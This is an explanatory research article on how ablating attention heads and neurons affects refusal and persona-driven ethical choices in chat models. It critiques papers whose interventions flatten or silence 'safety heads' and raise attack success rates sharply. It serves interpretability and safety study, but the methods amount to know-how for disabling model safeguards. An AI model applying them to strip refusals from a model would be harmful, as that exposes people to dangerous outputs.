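# Finding the attention heads behind compliance and ethical behaviour in language models by ablation

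## What attention heads do, and how removing one is measured

Large language models such as Llama and Gemma are transformers, neural networks that take a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. After the main training run, developers train chat models further so that they decline harmful requests and behave decently when a user asks them to make a decision. This further training changes many of the model's numerical parameters at once, without recording which ones produce refusals. Researchers can investigate by switching off a single small part of the network, called an attention head, and checking whether the model behaves differently. This is called ablation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) loosely compares it to a knockout experiment in genetics, where biologists disable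 one gene and observe what the organism can no longer do.

Ablation experiments have given mixed results. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found single heads whose removal made chat models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, told a model to play an unscrupulous character and removed its heads one at a time. Some removals made its choices worse and others made them better. People disagree about what to conclude. Some think a few heads are responsible for safety, others that opposed groups of heads compete, others that the behaviour is encoded in a direction of the model's activations to which many heads contribute, and others that ablation is a poor way to locate a behaviour. Judging between these views requires knowing what a head does and exactly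 what is lost when it is removed.

### How a head works

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. In Gemma-2-27B, the model in Singh's head experiment, the vector has 4,608 entries and 46 layers add to it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately.

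The attention part consists of heads running in parallel, 32 to a layer in Gemma-2-27B. For every token $i$, with residual stream vector $x_i$, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what token $i$ is looking for, the key $k_i$ for what it offers to later tokens, and the value $v_i$ for the content that a later token would receive from it. The head multiplies the query of the current token with the key of each token up to and including the current one, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

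$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \quad j \le i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vector, and the weights $A_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern. The head takes the weighted average of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, which maps this short vector back to the full width of the residual stream.

Textbook descriptions stack the results of all $n$ heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this comes to the same thing as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up:

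$$\text{MHA}(x)_i = W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_i^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r_i^{n} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{n} W_O^{h}\, r_i^{h}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{MHA}(x)_i$$

Single heads are natural to ablate because each contributes one term to the sum on the right, and an experimenter can remove that term and leave the others in place. In the formulas, the query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Some forms of ablation affect only one of these two functions.

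Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied, illustrate how attention heads work. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. It can't do this alone, because a key computed only from B contains no information about the token before it. A head in an earlier layer has to copy information about each token's predecessor into that token's residual stream, so that the induction head's key at B can match the query from the current A.

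### Three heads and a total

A toy example shows what "the effect of removing a head" means. Suppose three heads matter for refusal, and the model adds their contributions into one refusal total. On some harmful request, head A contributes +3, head B +1 and head C −2, for a total of 2. The model refuses whenever the total is above zero.

Without A the total is −1, and the model complies. Without B it is 1, so the model still refuses, with less to spare. Without C it is 4 and the model refuses more firmly. The ablation effect of a head $h$ is the score of the model without it minus the score of the intact model:

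$$\Delta_h = S(\text{model without } h) - S(\text{intact model})$$

That gives −3 for A, −1 for B and +2 for C, in each case the head's own contribution with its sign turned round.

An experimenter who records only whether the model refused will see a change here only from removing A, if heads are removed one at a time. Removing C changes the result on other prompts, where the intact total is just below zero and losing C raises it above zero. If A and C are both removed, B's +1 remains and the model refuses. The model therefore complies without A only if C is still there, so a single removal may not prove that one head carries a behaviour.

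The toy example is unrealistic in that its other numbers stay the same when a head is removed. In a transformer, every later layer takes the altered residual stream as its input, and later components sometimes make up for part of what the missing head did (self-repair). Olsson and colleagues also caution that if two heads do similar work, and the model rescales its activations before the output, removing either one alone can hide how much both matter.

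### Ways of removing a head

The crudest method replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros and runs the rest of the model with that change. Singh did this to one tested head at a time. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) zeroed the head's attention weights instead, in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, a study of how well models' predictions track human reading times. Zeroing the weights has the same result, because a weighted sum is zero when all its weights are zero.

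Zeroing a head's output removes everything the head writes, including the part that is the same for every prompt. That constant part can matter even when the head plays no meaningful role in the behaviour. The MLPs in later layers have learned to work with inputs of a typical size, and Olsson and colleagues warn that removing a head may push those inputs outside their usual range and "break" neurons. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts avoids this because it keeps the constant part and removes only the variation between prompts.

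Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its average can give different results. Suppose head C adds −2 on every prompt, harmful or harmless. Zeroing it raises the total from 2 to 4, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, because the average is also −2. C pushes against refusal but carries no information about the request. Whether it counts as part of the mechanism for recognising harm depends on whether one is asking about its effect on refusal or the information it carries.

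An average can also be a vector that the head never produces on any prompt. Experimenters avoid this by replacing the head's output with its output on a different prompt, which removes only what differs between the two prompts. The result then depends heavily on which prompt they choose. Using a harmless request of the same form tests what the head contributes to telling harmful from harmless, but using a second harmful request may leave that contribution in place. Suppose head A adds +3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. With the value from a harmless request, the total on our harmful request is −1 and the model complies. With the average over an even mix of both kinds, A still adds 1.5, the total is 0.5, and the model refuses. An experimenter using the harmless request would report that refusal depends on A, while one using the average would report that it doesn't.

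Zhou and colleagues edit a head's weights instead of its outputs, in two ways. The first, which they call scaling contribution, multiplies the head's value matrix by a very small number. The head attends to the same tokens as before but writes almost nothing, so this is close to zeroing. The second, undifferentiated attention, shrinks the query or the key matrix. All the scores are then near zero, so softmax gives every token the same weight. The fifth token in a text, for example, attends one fifth to itself and one fifth to each of the four before it. The value and output matrices are unchanged, so the head still writes an average of everything so far, but it can no longer pick out particular tokens.

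In both models that Zhou and colleagues tested, flattening damaged refusal consistently more than scaling did. They conclude that these heads work mainly by extracting features from the input. That may be right, but the comparison can't rule out that part of the extra damage comes from the flattened head's output. A flattened head still adds a vector that the intact head would not have added, and later layers have to work with this unfamiliar input, while a scaled-down head adds next to nothing.

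Ablations also differ in whether later heads can change where they attend. In what Olsson and colleagues call a "full" ablation, the experimenters set the chosen head's result to zero and let later layers recompute everything, including their attention patterns. A "pattern-preserving" ablation takes two runs. The experimenters first run the intact model on the text and save every head's attention pattern. They then run it again with the chosen head's result set to zero and all the attention patterns fixed to the saved ones. Later heads therefore attend to the same tokens as in the intact model, and only the content they copy can change.

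In the induction example, the earlier head copies information about each token's predecessor, which the induction head needs for its keys. Under full ablation of the earlier head, the induction head attends to the wrong places and stops completing the sequence. If attention patterns are held fixed during the ablation, the induction head still attends to the right token and copies much as before, so the earlier head looks close to useless although the mechanism can't run without it. A pattern-preserving ablation could similarly miss a safety head that flags a request as harmful so that later heads attend to the flag.

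The frozen version does make the arithmetic simpler. In a model without MLPs, once the attention patterns are fixed, each head acts linearly on its input. Removing a head then subtracts every term that contains it from the model's final scores, apart from a rescaling at the end. This is about as close as a real network gets to the three-head sum. The subtraction is no longer this simple in models with MLPs, which include every chat model. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, all on small models of up to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and they trust the results more for the models without them.

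### Reading the sign

Whether a positive ablation effect is an improvement depends on what the score measures. In Singh's experiment, the intact model, playing its character, scores 0.189 on a scale where lower is more ethical. Removing one particular head raises the score to 0.252, an effect of +0.063, so the model's choices become less ethical. In the three-head example, a higher score means more refusal, so the +2 from removing C is an improvement on a harmful request but could turn a helpful answer into a pointless refusal on a harmless one.

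| Score | Used by | What a rise after removal means |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate: share of harmful requests the model answers | Zhou and colleagues | More harmful answers |
| Ethical score of the chosen actions, lower is more ethical | Singh | Less ethical choices |
| Refusal total | Three-head example | Firmer refusal |
| Fit between the model's predictions and human reading times | Aoyama and Wilcox | Closer fit |
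| Loss at the 500th token minus loss at the 50th | Olsson and colleagues | Less benefit from a long context |

The sign of the score in the last row is easy to get backwards. The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so a model that benefits from a long context has a lower loss at the 500th token and a negative score. Olsson and colleagues define the score this way, but a few pages later they restate it as the 50th minus the 500th, which reverses the sign.

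In their experiments, removing most heads that were not induction heads also improved the models' scores for learning from context. They suggest that the damaged models had become worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for context to help with. Because the score is a difference, it can improve when the quantity being subtracted gets worse, so a clear improvement doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at learning from context.

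Some scores measure the size of a change but not its direction. To find candidate heads, Zhou and colleagues compare the model's output probabilities on a harmful request before and after removing a head, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so a head that supports refusal and a head that works against it can both score high. Zhou and colleagues argue that an aligned model is already refusing, so any large change must be towards answering. That seems a fair assumption for Llama-2-7b-chat, which answered about 4% of the harmful requests when intact. But Vicuna-7b-v1.5 answered about 27%, and on those requests removing a head could have moved the model towards refusing. Zhou and colleagues then check the selected heads with the attack success rate, which does show direction, but they don't check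 heads that were not selected in the first step.

### Two meanings of compliance

The word "compliance" covers two behaviours in this literature. In the work on refusal, a model complies when it answers a harmful request and refuses when it declines, typically opening with a phrase like "I cannot". Zhou and colleagues let the model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each request, then calculate the share of replies that a classifier judges harmful.

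Singh uses "compliance" differently, to mean going along with an assigned character and picking a worse action. An instruction before the task gives the model the character, such as a schemer from a television drama who regards morality as a weakness. The model then gets a short story and four possible actions. In one story, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child while a rich customer waits impatiently. Each action is rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, and the average of these ratings is its score. None of the four actions is a refusal, and an ethical choice is a different answer to the same question.

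So a head that matters for one kind of compliance may not matter for the other. A model could refuse every request for help with a crime and still send the family away when playing a character. Singh uses "compliance head" to mean a head whose removal makes the model's in-character choices more ethical. Removing such a head may or may not make the model refuse more requests.

### Directions and steering

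In the three-head example the model adds everything into a single number. A real residual stream has thousands of entries, but something like that number could exist inside it as the stream's position along one particular direction, with each head writing a bit more or a bit less along it. The usual way to look for such a direction is to record the activations $a(x)$ at one layer under two conditions, $P$ and $Q$, average each set and subtract:

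$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x \in Q} a(x)$$

A difference-in-means direction is the average activation under one condition minus the average under another. The conditions are often two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests. Singh instead ran the same 1,025 prompts, each featuring a corrupting character, through the original Gemma-2-27B and a version trained with rewards for moral reasoning. The direction is the trained version's average at layer 21 minus the original's, so it captures what the training changed, but only for prompts with that kind of pressure.

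Activation steering adds the direction back in while the model runs. With $\hat d$ for $d$ scaled to length one, the intervention on the residual stream $h_i$ of token $i$ is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\hat{d}$$

Singh applies it at every token. Because $\hat d$ has length one, $\alpha$ is simply the distance by which the stream moves, and a large-looking value means little until one knows how long the activations themselves are. (Deleting whatever part of the stream lies along a direction is a separate operation.)

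Ablation removes what one head writes, which varies with the prompt, while steering adds the same vector for every prompt. Removing A from the three-head model brings the total to −1. Steering by +2 then raises it to +1, and the model refuses again even though A is still missing, so successful steering doesn't show which head was removed. The same steering also makes the model refuse harmless requests. On these, A adds 0 and the total is −1, so the model would normally help, but steering raises the total to +1.

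Additive interventions often work in chat models, but that is an experimental finding and the architecture doesn't guarantee it. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. The stream at any layer is a plain sum of what the earlier layers added, but once someone adds a vector at layer 21, every later layer computes something different, through MLPs and normalisation steps that are not linear, and no simple formula gives the effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues write that the stream has "a deeply linear structure", and many people cite that as a reason to expect steering to work. But their analysis mostly covered small models without MLPs and set normalisation aside. In practice the strength of the added vector has to be found by trial and error, and Singh tried eleven values of $\alpha$, from 0 to 16,000.

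## The view that a few heads carry safety

On this view, a chat model's refusals depend on a handful of attention heads, and disabling one or a few of these heads removes most of the refusals. Zhou and colleagues make the best-developed case for it in an ICLR 2025 oral. They rank heads with a score that takes little compute, then disable the top-ranked heads and count how many harmful requests the model answers. The counts are striking, but their interpretation depends on what the score can detect and how the heads are disabled.

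### Ranking heads for one request

Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The direct way to find out which ones matter would be to remove each in turn and let the model write full replies to every harmful request. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this would take about 850 hours on one high-end GPU, compared with 6 hours for their method, which ranks heads without generating replies.

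Their score for a single request is the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$ it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the model without $h$:

$$\text{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\setminus h}\big) = \sum_v p(v \mid q)\,\log\frac{p(v \mid q)}{p_{\setminus h}(v \mid q)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If removing the head changes nothing, the score is zero. Each term is weighted by the intact model's probability, so the score is largest when tokens the intact model favoured become unlikely. In a model that refuses, those tokens are openings such as "I cannot".

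In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues took three public sets of harmful requests, found the head with the highest Ships for each request, and flattened that head's attention. The average success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 0.04 to 0.64, although one head makes up only about 0.006% of the model's parameters. For Vicuna-7b-v1.5, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

The 0.64 means that for most of the requests Llama refused, the search found some head whose flattening broke the refusal. The top head can differ from one request to the next, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of one fixed head. A model with many moderately important heads, each crucial for a different sort of request, could give the same result. To argue that a few heads carry safety, one needs evidence that the same heads matter across requests.

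### Ranking heads for a whole set of requests

The second version of Ships looks for such heads. Zhou and colleagues record the model's last-layer activation for every harmful request and stack these into a matrix $M$. They then apply singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix as $M = U\Sigma V^{T}$ and orders the columns of $U$ from the most prominent pattern in the data to the least. They do this once for the intact model, which gives $U_\theta$, and once for the model without the head, which gives $U_{\mathcal A}$. The score adds up the angles between the leading columns of the two:

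$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r=1}^{r_{\text{main}}} \phi_r, \qquad \cos\phi_r = \sigma_r\big(U_\theta^{T} U_{\mathcal A}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value and $\phi_r$ is a principal angle, the standard measure of how far one subspace tilts away from another. If only one column is used, $\phi_1$ is the angle between two lines, which is zero when the main pattern stays the same and 90 degrees when the new pattern has nothing in common with the old one.

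By the dimensions that Zhou and colleagues give, $M$ has one row per request, so each column of $U$ assigns a number to every request. $U$ therefore describes how the requests differ from one another inside the model. The directions in activation space are in $V$, which the score ignores. If removing a head rotated every request's activation in the same way, from a region where the model refuses to one where it answers, $U$ would stay the same and the head would score zero. Real ablations are messier, but the score could still underrate a head that does the same thing for every harmful request, as one would expect of a general safety head.

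Heads may also work in groups. The Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, or Sahara, builds a group greedily. It starts with the top head, tries adding each of the others, keeps the one that gives the highest combined score, and repeats, usually stopping at five heads or fewer. For Llama-2-7b-chat, finding a group of five this way takes about 5,000 evaluations, while trying every possible group of five would take around nine trillion. However, a greedy search can miss two heads that matter only as a pair.

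Disabling the top head from this ranking raised Llama's attack success rate by 0.63 on one set of requests and by 0.58 on another. Disabling a group of three heads raised it by 0.72 and 0.68. (The paper's introduction gives 0.72 as the rate after ablating the single most important head, but a later table lists that figure for three heads.) Larger groups raised the rate slightly less, and Zhou and colleagues explain that a model missing too many heads starts to produce nonsense, which they count as a failed attack. They compare the group of three, about 0.018% of the parameters, with earlier methods that located safety in neurons, layers or parts of the weight matrices. Those methods had to change 3 to 5% of the parameters to reach attack success rates between 0.58 and 0.73.

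The best evidence for concentration is independent of the score. Besides testing the heads that Ships selected, Zhou and colleagues disabled each of the 1,024 heads alone and reported the change in attack success rate. Most made almost no difference, and the few heads that mattered were the same on both sets of requests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every head contributes a little. But the intact model answers only about 4% of harmful requests, and that rate can hardly fall further, so disabling a head that works against refusal would look the same as disabling one that does nothing.

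The effect also held in a stricter setting that used the official Llama-2 prompt format and a system prompt. The intact model answered no harmful requests on any of the three sets, but after flattening, the rate of harmful requests answered could exceed 0.3.

### What counted as an answer

These experiments measure attack success with a list of rules. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains any of about forty words and phrases, including "I cannot" and "illegal" but also "However" and "In fact". Very short and repetitive replies count as harmless too. Every other reply counts as a successful attack.

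The rules can err in both directions. They count a detailed harmful answer as a refusal if "However" appears in the third sentence, which understates the ablation's effect. They also count a long, fluent reply that misses the point of the request as harmful if it uses none of the listed words, which overstates the effect. Zhou and colleagues were aware of the problem, since they read outputs by hand and extended the list after noticing that ablated models phrase things differently. The 0.64 probably still includes some replies that a careful reader wouldn't call harmful, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate how many.

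### Flattening a head and silencing it

The large effects in Llama described so far all come from flattening a head's attention. Silencing heads instead, by scaling down their value matrices, changed Llama's attack success rate at the dataset level by only −0.01 to +0.03 for every group size from one head to five.

This result counts against the view. If Llama needed the output of these heads to refuse, removing it should have made the model refuse much less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy in large models may make some safety heads look unimportant after ablation. Their account of safety heads as feature extractors doesn't explain the gap between flattening a head and silencing it, since a silenced head can't pass on any features either. That favours the other explanation from the first section, that the flattened head's unfamiliar output disrupts later layers.

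The comparison is imperfect because the two methods produce top-ten lists with very little overlap, so the results may concern different heads. In a further test, apparently on a single safety head, flattening again had the larger effect, with attack success rates of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 after silencing. But silencing raised Llama's rate by 0.32 and 0.41 when the search picked three heads afresh for each request. In Vicuna the two methods were closer, and on one set of requests silencing had a slightly larger effect (0.13 against 0.11, averaged over group sizes). So there is good evidence that flattening certain heads disrupts refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, and weaker evidence that refusal in the unmodified model depends on what those heads contribute.

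### General ability and the base model

Removing a head could also stop the model refusing by damaging it generally, so Zhou and colleagues tested general ability too. They ran Llama-2-7b-chat without its safety heads on five standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. Scores fell little, and with flattening they were typically higher than after two well-known pruning methods, which delete weights to make a model smaller. This is evidence against general damage as the explanation. However, in all five tests the model chooses among given answers, so they would not detect a model that still picks the right option but writes muddled paragraphs.

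Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 both started from the base model Llama-2-7b. The two models' ten highest-scoring heads overlapped substantially under either ablation method. Zhou and colleagues then replaced Llama-2-7b-chat's attention parameters with the base model's and left everything else unchanged. The hybrid refused almost as reliably as the original chat model.

If the attention parameters can go back to their values from before safety training with little loss of safety, that training can't have stored refusal mainly in the heads. More likely, the heads had already learned to pick up features that harmful requests share, and safety training taught other parts of the model, presumably the MLPs, to turn those features into a refusal. The heads would then carry safety only in the sense that refusal depends on them to detect those features.

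### A score without a sign

Neither version of Ships records the direction of a change, so both rest on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that any departure from refusal is a step towards answering. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, a study that shares an author with theirs, restate the score in a form that has a direction:

$$\text{Ships}'(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \max\big(0,\; P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - P_{\setminus h}(\text{refusal} \mid x)\big)$$

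$D$ is the set of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues present this formula as the original Ships, but the two formulas can rank heads differently. Suppose a model either refuses or answers a request, each with probability 0.5. Removing one head lowers the probability of refusal to 0.1, and removing another raises it to 0.9. The KL divergence is 0.51 in both cases, so the original score ranks the two heads equally. The restated score is 0.4 for the first head and 0 for the second.

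The difference matters less in a model that refuses firmly. If the intact model refuses with probability 0.99, a head whose removal lowers that to 0.5 has a KL score of 0.64, while one whose removal raises it to 0.999 scores 0.014. The probability can barely rise above 0.99, so heads that support refusal will dominate the ranking. But the KL score can still be high when the model only changes its wording, from "I cannot" to "I'm sorry". The restated score is unaffected by this switch if it counts both openings as refusals. Neither formula distinguishes a harmful answer from nonsense, since the refusal is absent in both cases.

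The restated score cannot detect heads that suppress refusal, because the maximum sets every rise in refusal to zero. The maximum also distorts the average for a head with mixed effects. If removing a head lowers refusal by 0.2 on half of the requests and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, the average change is zero but the score is 0.1. Leaving out the maximum would fix both problems.

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried a partial fix when applying the dataset-level score to models that take images as well as text. They ranked heads on 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused and again on 100 harmless questions about pictures, then dropped every head that ranked high in both. This filters out heads whose removal disturbs the model whatever the input, but the remaining heads may still either help or hinder refusal. Removing the top five raised the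 attack success rate by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. They measured this only on inputs that the model had previously refused, so any change in behaviour could only raise the rate.

### How few is a few?

SafeSeek also reports results on concentration, from a different kind of search. Yu and colleagues gave each candidate head and neuron (a single unit within a layer) an on-off switch, then trained the switches to find a small set whose removal stops the model from refusing but otherwise leaves it working as before. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they searched over heads alone, neurons alone and both together. They used a safety classifier to judge the replies, and their checks on general ability included MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

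| Removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 69.7% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2% |

The model has 1,024 heads, so 8.89% is 91 of them. Removing all 91 still left about two in five refusals and lowered the MMLU score by ten points, while removing a third of one percent of the neurons ended nearly all refusals and lowered the score half as much. The search settings differed somewhat between runs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. In these results, safety looks concentrated more in single neurons than in whole heads. Yu and colleagues also counted attention units as neurons in the neurons-only run, so the result doesn't show whether the important neurons are in attention or in the MLPs.

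The three runs also cast doubt on the idea of a single safety circuit. Each returned a different set, depending on the units it searched over, and removing any one of these sets breaks most refusals. A search that trains its switches to break refusal will find a set that does so, but other sets may do it equally well. Yu and colleagues also kept a small circuit (0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons) and removed everything else. They take the resulting attack success rate of 0% as proof that the circuit is sufficient for safety, but a network that refused everything or wrote only gibberish would also score 0%.

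Other work stays with heads but needs more of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score each head by how far its output $O_h$ at the last token of a request reaches along a refusal direction $r$, the difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

In four chat models, they rank the heads for each of 50 harmful requests and remove increasing numbers of the top ones. The share of harmful replies rises substantially as more heads are removed. Their examples of broken refusals have 20 to 50 heads removed. They stop at 200, about a fifth of the heads in most of these models, because the replies become very short or incoherent. At that point, 46% of Qwen-7B-Chat's replies said that the model wasn't sure what the user meant. "A few" therefore means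 tens of heads here, compared with one to three in Zhou and colleagues.

The absolute value in the formula may be part of the reason. In the first section's three-head example, the contributions to refusal were +3, +1 and −2. Ranking by absolute value puts the −2 head second, so removing the top two heads removes one that promotes refusal and one that suppresses it. The remaining +1 head keeps the model refusing. An unsigned ranking can make safety look more widely spread than it is, because the effects of removing the top heads partly cancel out.

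Huang and colleagues find safety heads mainly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues find them mainly in the early layers. Both could be right, because a score based on the refusal direction picks out heads that write along that direction themselves, while Ships also picks out heads whose output later components depend on to write along it.

If safety depends on few heads, training might spread it over more. Huang and colleagues tested this by training each model on its own replies to 256 harmful instructions while switching off, on average, a random half of its heads. They left all heads on for ordinary instructions. After this training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as they removed heads, as might be expected of models trained to refuse with heads missing. The models also resisted attacks that involve no ablation. Three known kinds of adversarial prompting,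 one of them in two variants, had succeeded against the original models in 38 to 100% of cases. After training, the rate was 4% or lower in fourteen of sixteen combinations of model and attack, and 21% in the worst.

Scores on general tests changed little, and refusals of harmless requests rose by two points in one model and fell slightly in the other three. But Huang and colleagues compare the retrained models only with the originals. Without a model given the same extra training with all its heads on, one can't tell how much of the improvement comes from spreading safety across heads and how much from 256 more training examples of handling harmful requests.

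By September 2026, researchers still had not agreed on how many heads carry safety. *First Token Matters* (2026) treats 200 heads as the safety heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that most heads write very little along the refusal directions and that a relatively small subset accounts for the signal, with late MLPs also contributing. Its ablations measure where the activations lie along those directions rather than whether the model refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes refusal as "a distributed write", partly on the basis of how much each head in OLMo-3 contributes to the decision. The location of the heads also varies between models. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) ranks heads by how much they attend to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before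 a conversation. Nearly half of the top 20 are in a single layer in Llama-3-8B, while those in Gemma-2-9B are spread over 14 layers.

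## The view that opposed heads compete, from studies of refusal

Most of the rankings described so far cannot tell a head that supports refusal from one that works against it. A second view puts that difference at the centre. On this view, whether a model refuses depends on the balance between heads that push in opposite directions, so a model that answers a harmful request may still have every head that favours refusing. Removing the right heads should then make it refuse more. (Singh's persona experiment also found removals with opposite effects, but on ethical choices, where the model never refuses.)

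In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied an early, harmless case of conflicting instructions. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete factual statements truthfully but forbade it to use one word. For a statement about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, the two instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California" but not if it is "Florida". Forbidding the right answer cut the model's odds of giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one.

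The residual stream at the last token of the prompt is a sum of 1,057 terms: the token's initial vector and the outputs of 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs. To measure what component $i$ adds to the suppression, Wang and colleagues took its output $r_i$ from the prompt with the conflict, $p_c$, and put it into the sum for the matching prompt without one, $p_{nc}$:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{LO}\Big(r_i(p_c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(p_{nc})\Big) - \text{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j(p_{nc})\Big)\Big]$$

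LO is the log-odds of the right answer, so a negative $\Delta_i$ means the component helps to suppress that answer. Later layers don't run again after the swap, so the formula measures only what the component itself adds to the final sum.

They then swapped in the components one after another, starting with the most suppressive. The first 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) were enough on average to reproduce the full suppression. The 13b and 70b versions of the model needed 36 and 34, although they have many more components.

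The other 1,022 components also have effects, but these must roughly cancel out if 35 components already produce the full effect, because swapping in all 1,057 is the same as running the prompt with the conflict. As more components are swapped in, the suppression grows beyond the full effect, then drops back sharply at the end, when the components that favour the right answer are added. One of these "anti-suppression" heads raises the odds of the right answer by about 2%, while the strongest suppressing head cuts them by 57%. Several components together suppress the answer more than the sum of their separate effects, though the gap is small when there are few of them.

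The ten most important heads give about 20% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and they tend to lower the probability of whatever word they attend to. They can therefore suppress a word that isn't forbidden. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with 96.3% probability, but this fell to 17.7% when Wang and colleagues described the assistant in the prompt as being "from California". Restoring the top suppressing head's output from the normal run raised the probability to 37.3%, restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and also restoring four MLPs raised it to 94.3%. So a few heads can suppress a correct answer, with MLPs contributing a good part of the effect. However, the conflict here is over a single word, and a refusal involves more than withholding one word.

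### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for opposed heads in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. Many of these models answer harmful requests readily. To find out whether they fail to recognise the harm or recognise it and answer anyway, Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations:

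$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{T} h_j + b)$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe was trained on the last layer's activation at the final token before the reply, using 256 examples, half of them harmful requests that the model refused and half harmless ones that it answered. It classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly.

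Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score on harmful requests rises gradually and levels off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then falls abruptly in the last few tokens, which are the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. They call this fall the refusal cliff. It is larger in deeper layers, and safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, show little or none. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an immediate reply made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

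Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse and that something then suppresses the intention. The claim that they intend to refuse is open to doubt. The probe's two training classes differ in whether the request was harmful as well as in whether the model refused, so a high score during the reasoning may only mean that the model represents the request as harmful. That explanation fits the low score at the end less well, because the request is still harmful. At that position, where the probe was trained, the score seems to track the coming reply. A more cautious reading is that the model represents the request as harmful throughout its reasoning, but that this representation has too little influence when the reply begins.

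The format might also cause some of the fall. *First Token Matters* examines the opposite end of the reasoning, its first token, by reading each layer's activation as if it were the model's final output. In the deep layers, words that typically open a refusal fall in the ranking while "Okay" and "Alright" rise. This happens both when the model eventually refuses and when it gives a harmful answer. Refusal signals can therefore drop where the text changes form even if the model later refuses. But format can't fully explain the cliff, because well-aligned models also close their reasoning and don't show it.

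### Tracing the fall to single heads

The marker that closes the reasoning is the same for every prompt, yet the score falls only on harmful ones. The difference must come from earlier tokens, which can affect the marker only through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore measured each head's contribution at the cliff. For head $h$ in layer $i$, they worked out $\Delta h_{i,h}$, the vector that the layer's attention would add to the residual stream if all its other heads were silent, and passed that vector alone through the probe:

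$$s_{i,h} = W^{T} \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

Unlike the Ships score, this score can be positive or negative. A small fraction of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, contributed strongly against refusal, and Yin and colleagues named them refusal suppression heads. Zero doesn't exactly separate support from opposition, because the formula adds $b$ for every head, so a head that writes nothing scores $b$. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

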